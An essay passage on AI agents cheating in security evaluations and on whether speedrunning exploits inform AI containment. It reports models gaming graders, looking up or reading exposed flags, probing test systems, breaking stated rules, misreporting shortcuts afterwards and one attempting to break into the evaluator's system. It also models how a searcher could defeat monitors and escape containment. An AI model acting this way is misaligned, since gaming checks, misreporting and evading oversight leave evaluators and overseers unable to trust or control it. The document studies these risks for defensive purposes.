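AI could also serve as the second reviewer in a capture-recapture estimate. It would be most useful if it missed different flaws than people do, because the overlap between their findings would then give a better estimate of the true total. Two AI systems trained on similar material could agree closely and still both miss the same mistake.

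## AI agents in security tests

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI agent that, while being trained on a boat-racing game, found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players without finishing the course.

Evaluators now have the same problem with much more capable agents. An evaluator gives the agent a task and some tools, and an automatic grader checks whether the agent succeeded. In security tests, the task is often a capture-the-flag challenge from a past contest for humans, and it may still contain flaws that its author missed.

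Evaluators have a big advantage over contest organisers because they keep a transcript of everything an agent does and can later count the shortcuts it took.

### Searching old transcripts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in tests it had already run. It published the results in late 2025 in Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, whether or not the model understood that exploiting the gap was unwanted. This is close to what contest organisers mean by an unintended solution.

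CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had several AI models review each one, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The models were given a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently worked. Challenge authors hide flags in so many ways that an odd-looking route may be the right one, so the models raised too many false alarms until CAISI also gave them the intended solutions.

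CAISI sorted the cases into leaked solutions, where the agent gets an answer it shouldn't have, and gamed graders, where the agent passes the automatic check without doing the task.

| Test | Task | Shortcut that worked | Kind | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve challenges from human hacking contests | Found the flag or a published solution online | Leaked solution | 0.3% |
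| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in public software | Looked up how somebody had later fixed the bug | Leaked solution | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in public software | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | Gamed grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Attack a server through a specified flaw | Caused the required effect in another way | Gamed grader | 4.8% |

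Most of these percentages are based on very few cases. On Cybench's 40 challenges, CAISI found three cases by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its older model o3. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks, and CAISI found seven cases, all by o3 or o4-mini. The reviewers may have missed others, so CAISI calls the percentages lower bounds.

The rate on CVE-Bench is higher because its grader checked what had happened to the server but not how the agent had caused it. If the task was to use a particular flaw to make the server stop responding, an agent could pass by overloading the server instead.

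According to CAISI, at least three of CVE-Bench's 15 tasks had a loophole that more than one model used. An evaluator can therefore stop several models by fixing one task. The overlap also suggests that these loopholes were easy to find, and that trying a test on more models of the same generation may reveal fewer new ones than evaluators would hope.

Evaluators also make the packaging mistakes that organisers of human contests make. CAISI found that agents had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. *CausalGame* (2026) describes a similar leak in a test of how well agents work out causes and effects in games. Agents could see the name of the scenario they were meant to investigate, and 13 models repeated it in 20% to 62% of their final reports. The designers noticed the leak only because some reports were suspiciously well informed, and they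 then hid the name.

### Defences that held

Many attempted shortcuts failed. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it on at least one Cybench challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models sometimes edited the tests used to grade their work. The grader restores the original tests before scoring, so the edits had no effect. In the hacking tests, some models weakened a practice copy of the program they were supposed to attack. The real target was on another machine and was unaffected.

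These defences worked because the agent couldn't reach whatever decided its score. The evaluator doesn't have to predict how a model will edit the tests, since restoring the files undoes any edit. The programmers of Super Mario World had no such protection against SethBling, who could make the console jump straight to the credits. But restoring the tests doesn't help if they are poor. In its five successful cases, o4-mini changed the program so that it passed the tests without really fixing the bug.

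*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested such protections in a controlled comparison. Thaman gave 13 models data-processing and programming tasks, first in an ordinary test environment where the agent could reach some of the grader's files, and then in a hardened environment that protected the grading files, restricted what else the agent could read and checked each step. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed about 83% of the tasks.

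Combining the protections worked better than using any one of them. Stricter boundaries around the grader cut shortcuts by 41.5%, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. The newest models in this comparison date from 2025. Thaman expects better models to find subtler shortcuts, so evaluators would have to keep improving their defences.

Restricting internet access is harder to get right. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its programming tests now run offline, while agents in its hacking tests can install software and visit a list of approved websites. An approved list is better than a list of forbidden sites because CAISI doesn't have to know every site that hosts a solution. But real attackers can look things up, so a test with little internet access may underestimate what a model could do.

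### Reused and live challenges

An evaluator can also use challenges so new that nobody has published a solution. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes a system that enters AI agents in hacking contests while the contests are still running. The system sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents together appear as one team on the scoreboard.

Lee and colleagues tested three models, each with two agent programs (software that lets a model use tools). The agents entered five live contests in 2025 and tried 180 challenges from a collection of older ones. With up to three attempts at each challenge, they solved an average of 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones.

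These agents had no web search tool, so looking up solutions probably explains little of the gap. The old challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and the models may have memorised published solutions during training. The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime's ratings suggest the contests were about equally difficult, but the ratings cover whole contests rather than single challenges. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty.

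They also told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. The success rate on the old challenges fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This fits with models remembering solutions, but the difference is only 14 solves out of 360, and some of it may be chance.

Lee and colleagues then added web search to one of the agent programs and ran it on the old challenges again. Its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the logs, they found 71 cases where the agent had taken a shortcut. It had copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. In one case, the agent found a public software package that contained every flag in the collection.

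The two success rates correspond to 68 solves without web search and 130 with it, counting the three models separately. If all 71 shortcuts produced a correct flag, only 59 of the 130 solves used no known shortcut, which is fewer than the 68 without search. The agent seems to have looked up some answers that it could have worked out for itself.

The models in this study, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, and current ones would probably solve far more of both sets. A live challenge also doesn't stay new for long, because players publish their solutions after the contest.

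### Where the flag came from

A new challenge can still have a badly hidden flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four collections, including Cybench. For each attempt, they listed the agent's actions and the results in order and found where the flag first appeared. They counted the flag as earned if the agent had carried out a real attack on the target before that point.

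AI models judged whether an attack had occurred. When a flag first appeared in an agent's own reasoning, people decided where it had come from. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had earned the flag and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had obtained it without a visible attack.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
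|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target and then saw the flag | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it where it lay exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, got it from other information in the run, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Only one of the 1,056 flags came from a guess, which fits CAISI's experience. Exposed flags were nine times as common as remembered and looked-up ones combined. An agent that reads an exposed flag may have come across it while exploring, not while looking for a shortcut. Milner and colleagues admit that in very easy challenges even people can't always tell whether reading the flag was a shortcut or the solution.

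The order of events matters because the same action can be part of a legitimate solution in one run and a shortcut in another. Milner and colleagues tried a simpler method that searched for keywords in the action that first revealed the flag. It marked 28% of the earned flags and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it could not distinguish between them.

Counting only flags that followed a visible attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. The reduction varied much more between collections of challenges than between models. On Cybench, 31% of the flags had neither a visible attack nor sound reasoning behind them, compared with 9% in the collection with the lowest share. For exposed flags, how people build a challenge seems to matter more than which model attempts it.

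### Rules in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to take shortcuts. Like the rules of a glitchless speedrun, this instruction leaves the shortcuts available, so somebody has to check that the agent followed it.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the effect of such rules. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, with web search available, and ran each challenge with three prompts. The first didn't mention shortcuts. The second, with standard rules, told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look up the solution or take the flag from the test system. The third, with strict rules, listed the forbidden actions and warned of monitoring and automatic failure. An AI model and a pattern-matching program checked all the transcripts, and people settled the doubtful cases.

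| | No rules | Standard rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempted shortcut | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Correct flags from runs with a shortcut | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Challenges solved without a shortcut | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs in which the agent looked for a solution online | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs in which the agent probed the test system | 15 | 29 | 20 |

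(One model's runs failed under the standard rules, so that column covers 21 models.)

The rules stopped shortcuts and also led the models to solve more challenges legitimately. Claude Opus 4.8 got 19 flags without rules, only eight of them legitimately. Under the standard rules, it got 20, all legitimately. Like the agent in the CTFusion study, it had been looking up answers it didn't need. Each model tried each challenge only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that a difference of four challenges or fewer could be chance, but Opus 4.8's legitimate solves rose by 12.

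It is fair to object to the word "cheating" for the runs without rules, because the models had a search tool, nobody had told them not to look for solutions, and human players routinely search the web. The 33% figure therefore partly measures how badly the evaluators had explained what they wanted. The objection doesn't apply to the runs with strict rules, where agents still attempted a forbidden shortcut in 8.5% of runs. In seven of those runs, the agent mentioned the rule before breaking it.

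Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that rules partly redirect agents from one kind of shortcut to another. Online searches fell by 84%, while probing of the test system increased slightly, and seven models probed it under the strict rules but not without rules. Much of the increase came from Google's two models, which account for 12 of the 29 cases under the standard rules, up from two without rules. One of them had unusually long runs. Without Google's models, there were 13 cases without rules, 17 under the standard rules and 17 under the strict rules. Rules plainly did little to reduce probing, but the evidence that they increased it is weak.

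The experiment also can't show which part of the strict prompt made the difference. A clear list of forbidden actions might have been enough without the threat. CAISI's experience suggests that writing such a list takes care. Its old prompt for CVE-Bench forbade looking up "any additional information" about the flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download and study the target's source code, as human researchers do.

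### Five models at the UK's AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the results of a search for shortcuts in its own hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that uses an action outside the task's scope or against the rules. An AI monitor looked for attempts, including failed ones, and AISI treats its counts of them as lower bounds.

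All five models attempted shortcuts. The rates in the table come from AISI's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The last column shows the models' results on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

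| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Expert tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 48.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 68.6% |

These rates are far above CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench and below the 33% that Kouremetis and colleagues report in *Every Model Cheats* for runs without rules. The three studies aren't comparable. CAISI's percentages include only shortcuts that worked and mostly concern older models, and AISI's tests had rules.

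AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models didn't reliably mention their shortcuts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often called the shortcuts permitted. Evaluators therefore can't rely on an agent's account of how it got a flag and have to read the transcript.

### Capability and the number of shortcuts

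AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it attempts shortcuts, and thinks that the way a company trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats. The table supports this. For each company, the model that solved more expert tasks attempted fewer shortcuts, although these differences are small enough to be chance. The difference between the companies is less likely to be chance. OpenAI's models attempted shortcuts in 12.7% of runs and Anthropic's in 8.4%.

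Kouremetis and colleagues also found no clear link across their 22 models. They compared shortcut attempts with the number of challenges each model solved legitimately, but a model that takes a shortcut gives up the chance of a legitimate solve. Legitimate solves under the strict rules measure ability better, since few shortcuts interfere with them. By that measure, the correlation between ability and shortcut attempts when there were no rules is about 0.2, which could easily be chance with only 22 models.

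Two comparisons by Thaman show how much training can matter. In Thaman's ordinary environment, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The second comparison was between two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built on the same base. The model that DeepSeek then trained mainly by reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, and the other in 0.6%.

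*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on ten kinds of work, most of which contained a planted opportunity to cheat. The overall cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The software surrounding a model can also change the result. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with Meta's own agent program and in 97% with a general-purpose one.

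Capability could still matter even if a simple comparison doesn't show it. A stronger model is probably better at spotting shortcuts, but it can also solve more tasks without needing them. These effects would partly cancel out.

There is some evidence that models try harder to find shortcuts when a task is difficult or impossible. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding any new shortcuts, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often. For o3, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. In the most persistent attempt AISI saw, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation system from outside. AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and says the attempt could have worked if the system had been less secure.

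An impossible task can't be solved honestly, so only the ability to find a shortcut should matter. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, and CAISI's *Background* notes that more capable models generally cheated more on them. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, discovered fewer of the planted opportunities than three newer ones and were less likely to use those they discovered. The newer models differ in training as well as ability, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

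*SpecBench* (2026) is poor evidence that stronger models are less inclined to take shortcuts. It measures the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps in long programming tasks. But a weak model can have a large gap because it writes worse programs, without trying to game the tests.

AISI's result is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models attempt more shortcuts, at least among leading models with broadly similar abilities. But AISI warns that a stronger model could do more harm, and be harder to catch, even if it attempts shortcuts no more often. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed cases in which agents under test had acted on outside systems.

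## Whether the lesson carries over to AI containment

Some people who worry about advanced AI recommend watching glitch-heavy speedruns to get a feel for strong optimisation. One of their examples is a Super Mario 64 run whose maker plans every frame to press one button as few times as possible. A program can work well in ordinary use and still fail when somebody steers it into the few states where it misbehaves.

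Speedrunners study a game from outside, with access to its code and memory, whereas a contained AI system is more like a character inside the game. Sceptics object to the comparison for this reason, but outside knowledge isn't essential for finding exploits. The agent in OpenAI's boat race found its lagoon exploit by trial and error, from inside the game.

### The argument in five premises

The comparison is easier to test as an argument. It needs five premises:

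1. Designers miss some of the routes that work.
2. Stronger searchers find routes that weaker searchers miss.
3. Some AI systems will be stronger searchers than the people who contain them.
4. At least one of these systems will look for a way past its limits.
5. It will search under conditions that let persistent searchers succeed.

If all five are true, containment that relies on its designers having thought of every escape route will probably fail eventually. This conclusion doesn't apply to containment that works even when its designers have missed a route.

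Games and contests provide plenty of evidence for the premise that designers miss routes, though it isn't true of every design. Attackers broke a much smaller share of the gallery logs than of the cash machines, and Yang and colleagues found no errors in the proved part of the CompCert compiler. The other four premises need more argument.

### Nearest unblocked strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave two reasons to think stronger searchers will find what designers miss. Both appeared on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

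In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers heavily penalise this, so the system plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to give people drugs at all, it considers paying somebody else to do it, and later an advertising campaign.

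Each penalty does what the programmers wrote, but none of them changes why the system favoured heroin. If *U*(*x*) is the score that the system gives to an option *x*, and *B* is the set of blocked options, the system chooses

the *x* outside *B* with the highest *U*(*x*)

Suppose heroin scores 100, a similar drug 99 and telling jokes 40. If designers block heroin, the system switches to the similar drug, not to jokes. A wider block may return it to jokes for a while, until it is capable enough to think of something outside the block that scores 98. Similarly, when Retro removed a root that Metroid Prime's speedrunners had been using, they jumped from a ledge instead.

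Yudkowsky expects this pattern when a system searches for anything that achieves its goal, the domain is too complicated for people to describe every option similar to a blocked one, and people can't define exactly what they want. Chess programmers avoid endless patches because they can define a win exactly, even though they can't list all the good moves.

Designers of containment are somewhere in between. "No data leaves this machine" is far easier to define than human happiness. But a useful AI system has to send out something, such as answers or computer code, so the designers must also define which outputs are harmless.

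Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the article that the problem mostly counts against building a system to maximise something and then patching it with penalties, which he thought nobody sensible would do. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced systems would end up searching for the maximum of something even if their developers had started from a different design.

The agents in *Every Model Cheats* attempted far fewer shortcuts once the prompt listed the forbidden ones. This was not much like Yudkowsky's example, because a system that cared only about the flag would have moved to the nearest shortcut missing from the list. But a rule in a prompt is a request, and the agents may have obeyed it because their developers had trained them to follow instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system that doesn't care what its developers want.

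### Options that a weaker mind can't list

Yudkowsky also argues that a weaker player can't predict everything a stronger one will do. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, he calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when it has options that people can't foresee. The name is a little misleading, because it describes the limits of people's predictions, not the strength of any box.

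The strong form of the argument is that people wouldn't recognise the winning option even if they saw it. Somebody in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. A system can also surprise people without being cleverer than they are, if it searches a part of the problem that people find hard to handle.

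How far this goes depends on the domain. *rich domain*, a companion article, calls a domain rich if it meets two conditions:

- People can't search all the best strategies, because there are too many and they are too irregular.
- People can't easily use what they know about the domain to prove that some event won't happen or that some goal is out of reach.

Noughts and crosses meets neither condition. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, so a computer can check them all. Even a superintelligent player can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

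This is true only of the abstract game. Two people at a real table can distract each other, offer bribes or alter a mark while the other isn't looking. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* has a similar list for chess. A computer that plays noughts and crosses is a physical object that uses electricity and produces output for people to read, and the rules of the game don't limit any of that. SethBling exploited a similar gap between the rules of Super Mario World and the console that ran it.

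Yudkowsky would give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, unless it can do little more than report whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. He offers this figure as a judgment, without deriving it.

But designers can limit what a player can achieve without listing the player's possible moves. A chess player with only a king left can't checkmate anybody, however skilled the player is, and even a beginner can be sure of this without predicting any moves. Containment needs similar limits on what an AI can achieve. They are hard to establish for a real machine because the designer's proof applies to a description of the machine, which may leave something out.

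Some limits on intelligence exist without anyone designing them. *The Power of Intelligence* gives the example of predicting what a human brain will do, which even unlimited thinking power could do only up to a point. A plan that depends on such a prediction can fail however clever the planner is, but a searcher that can try again relies less on predictions.

### The dispute over the security mindset

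The most disputed premise is that an AI system will look for a way past its limits. Yudkowsky wants AI developers to adopt what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, the habit of thinking about how somebody could make a system fail.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, explains why ordinary testing isn't enough. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A tester trying a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2291 seconds on average to find one, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Someone who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from this directed search, even if the searcher isn't hostile.

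The dialogue contrasts this mindset with "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file of users' passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Someone with a security mindset has the computer store only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. A hash is enough to check a password but very hard to turn back into one, so an attacker who reads the whole file still can't log in.

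Yudkowsky concludes that AI developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something. They also shouldn't count on a system being too slow or too weak to do harm. A system that gains a new ability should wait for a person to approve before using it, so that safety doesn't depend on somebody noticing in time and stopping it.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* expresses the difficulty in terms of logic. Someone building a bridge needs this to be true:

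There is a design *d* that works.

Someone building a secure system needs more:

There is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* that opponents can think of, *d* survives *a*.

A design that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one. Yudkowsky accepts that AI differs from ordinary security in one respect, since an AI system that turns out well isn't an adversary, but he calls that condition "a large 'if'".

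Critics think security is the wrong model because developers make the system, including what it tries to do. Attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. But if a training method produces a well-behaved system 99% of the time, the mathematics behind it won't change to defeat the developers next time. These critics would rather train a system that doesn't try to escape than contain one that does. They point out that parents don't raise good children by treating them as attackers. A well-behaved system might even help by avoiding situations that could corrupt it.

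The critics add that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a secure system. Developers can double a network's size or join parts of two models and often get something that works, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption method can make it useless. Intuitions from security may therefore lead to wrong predictions about AI.

The argument from tolerance is the weaker of the two. Developers who double a network's size aren't trying to break it, and a network that still works after such changes can fail on an input someone chose to make it fail. Simple strategies have beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting gaps in what the programs learned.

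The argument from training is much better, and it bears on how often anyone will need containment, but it doesn't show that containment can be weaker. Although training itself isn't an adversary, containment is there in case a badly trained system is one.

The chance of a break is the chance that a system looks for a way past its limits, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it looks. If a system looks in one run out of 1,000 and succeeds in one out of 1,000 of those, a break happens once in a million runs, and a developer may carry out millions. Halving either rate halves the number of breaks, so a developer who finds containment hard to improve can instead work on training the system to look less often.

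### Demonstrating failures first

Another objection is that nobody has to worry about a failure until someone demonstrates it. Security researchers have a rude slogan for this, "POC or GTFO", where POC stands for proof of concept, a working example of an attack. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the pseudonymous writer lc explains why the field needs the slogan. People remember warnings that came true and forget those that came to nothing, which creates an incentive to predict every possible disaster. Inexperienced hackers also find it easy to imagine attacks that almost work. lc compares them to chess players who start "seeing ghosts", threats that aren't on the board, and lose because they misjudge their real weaknesses.

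lc imagines a party guest in the 1980s who warns a programmer that the language C makes it easy to corrupt a program's memory by accident. Without a demonstration, the two of them agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't normally have worked. When the guest comes back with a working example, they choose a better defence, which stops the computer from running code in the affected part of memory.

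In lc's story, however, attackers soon get round the better defence too, because it blocks only the attack the programmer was shown. lc prefers to change the language or its compiler so that memory corruption can't happen. Demonstrations can correct false beliefs about how an attack works, but a designer who responds only to demonstrations is likely to end up with a collection of defences that each block one route.

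Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, offer parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. An argument from video games to AI is open to the same complaint, and only evidence about AI systems can fully answer it.

Nobody should want a full demonstration of the worst case, though. A later reviewer of lc's post makes this point about a misaligned superintelligence. The reviewer thinks the emphasis on demonstrations has been good for the field, but suggests a milder rule, that people without a demonstration should admit they are unsure. Security researchers don't always wait for a demonstration. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on encryption that could resist quantum computers, although the best demonstration at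 the time was a quantum computer that had factored the number 15.

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Models of similar ability took shortcuts at very different rates, which supports the critics' view that training shapes what a system tries to do. But all five models in AISI's tests attempted forbidden shortcuts, and in July OpenAI's models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can get past the limits of a test without their developer intending it, but not that a system would try to escape human control permanently.

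### Search conditions compared

Speedrunners succeed partly because nearly everything about their situation helps them. A contained AI system is in a different position.

| Condition | Speedrunner with an old game | Contained AI system | Who benefits from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free retries | Unlimited | As many as the developer allows | Designer |
| Private copies | Owns the game and can save its state | Usually none | Designer |
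| Shared discoveries | Publishes them | Can share them only if channels exist | Mostly the designer |
| Designer's motive to prevent a break | Weak | Strong | Designer |
| Monitoring | None that matters | Can cover every action | Designer |
| Time to patch | Too late once the game is sold | Possible, if the first break does little harm | Depends on the harm |
| Cost of one failure | Almost nothing | Possibly enormous | Searcher |
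| Wanting the goal | Certain | Uncertain | Designer |

Most of these advantages exist only if the developer creates them. A limit on retries works only if somebody counts every attempt, including those made during training, where a system can learn from its failures. Private copies of the containment system would work like save states and would also let a searcher practise unobserved. Developers who build the system from public software lose some of the advantage of withholding copies, because a model may have been trained on the code.

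It is harder to judge whether the lesson about shared discoveries carries over to AI, because copies of a model are so alike. Copies that all try the same idea add little to the search for a way out, which helps the designer. But if the idea works for one copy, it will probably work for the rest.

Designers can miss ways to break a system even when they have a strong motive to prevent it. Organisers of hacking contests and teams in Build It, Break It, Fix It knew that others would attack their programs, and they still overlooked some routes of attack.

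Monitoring could make the biggest difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a monitor catches it with probability *q*, and otherwise nothing changes and the system tries again. If the first catch ends the search, the chance that the system succeeds before then is

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

Without a monitor, *q* is zero, and a searcher who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 in 10, the chance of success is only about 0.1%. But a stronger searcher may raise *p* by choosing better attempts and lower *q* by making them look more innocent. If *p* rises tenfold and *q* falls to a tenth, the chance of success rises to about 9%, roughly 90 times higher.

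The formula also assumes that the supervisor stops the system at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner. Yudkowsky's approval rule would remove this weakness, because the system would have to wait for permission however slow the supervisor was.

How quickly people can patch a flaw depends on how quickly they can understand it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a computer-checked proof can help with results like this, but experts often still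 have to check that the right theorem was proved. If AI systems find flaws faster than people can check and repair them, patching will be less useful than it is now.

The harm from one containment failure could outweigh everything else in the table. Nintendo lost nothing when players crossed the barrier in The Wind Waker. If a containment system is 1,000 times less likely to fail than a game, but its failure does a million times as much harm, the expected harm is still 1,000 times greater.

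How persistently an AI system pursues a goal may depend on the people who use it. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, it reported that there was nothing easy to find and didn't really try. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and later sent three more messages, refusing a change of target and asking for hard, publishable results. Claude then worked for days and produced about a billion tokens (short pieces of text). Its persistence was like a speedrunner's, but came partly from the researcher's instructions. Developers have good commercial reasons to build that persistence into their models, and the models won't always apply it to goals the developers would approve of.

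### Obstacles that depend on the searcher's strength

An obstacle that stops today's AI systems may not stop next year's, so designers need to know which obstacles weaken as the searcher improves. Those that rely on the searcher being clumsy, slow or ignorant are vulnerable. For example, some speedrunning tricks were thought too difficult for any human until players learned to perform them. A monitor that has to understand what a system is doing also becomes less effective as the system's plans become harder to follow.

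Other obstacles are just as hard for a more intelligent attacker. If a flag consists of 20 random letters and the organisers allow five guesses, anyone's chance of guessing it is about 1 in 4 × 10^27. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret random key of the same length, offers a similar guarantee. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of thought can identify the real one.

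These guarantees depend on the letters being random, the organisers counting the guesses correctly, and nobody reusing the key or letting it leak. A stronger searcher has no advantage in guessing but may be better at finding an assumption that is false.

Adding obstacles doesn't always help. The German Enigma machine scrambled letters with a series of wheels. In 1926 its designers added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. As Arbital recounts, the reflector also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which was extremely useful to codebreakers.

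Most modern cryptography belongs between the obstacles that a stronger searcher weakens and those that hold against anyone. Its designers rely on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and the guarantee has roughly this form:

If nobody can solve problem *H* in fewer than *T* steps, then nobody can break the system in fewer than about *T* steps.

This is much better than a list of blocked attacks, because it covers attacks the designer never imagined. But the assumption is about what searchers can do. RSA, a common method, relies on it being hard to find the prime factors of a very large number. Mathematicians have good reasons to think this is hard for ordinary computers, but they have not proved it, and they know that a large quantum computer could do it efficiently. Even the scrambled passwords in Yudkowsky's dialogue rest on such an assumption, which is why he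 would also stop attackers from reading the file.

### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic showed how quickly such an assumption can change. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

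The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether this was possible. Similarly, in 2009 Metroid Prime's speedrunners knew of a way round the final boss but had no usable method of getting there.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that would cut the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes. The real steps are slower, and Green says the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Larger keys are still safe in practice. Doubling the key size restores the original security, but it also removes much of what made HAWK attractive.

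Neither of the July attacks threatened anyone. No deployed system used HAWK, and the attack on AES covered seven of its ten rounds of scrambling and needed an impossible amount of data. Human cryptographers also break proposed schemes. In an earlier competition, they found that a laptop could break a candidate called SIKE in an hour.

The next discoveries did concern cryptography in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that each company, while trying out models it had not yet released, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", so they are not programming mistakes and reviewing code would not have revealed them. As with an old game cartridge, the searchers had become better at finding flaws in an unchanged design.

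This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can be better at finding ways past an obstacle than the experts who rely on it. The evidence is hard to weigh because the companies don't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. "Weaknesses" could mean anything from a practical break to a speed-up that nobody can use yet. By lc's standard, outsiders have no proof of concept, although the companies have an obvious reason not to publish one.

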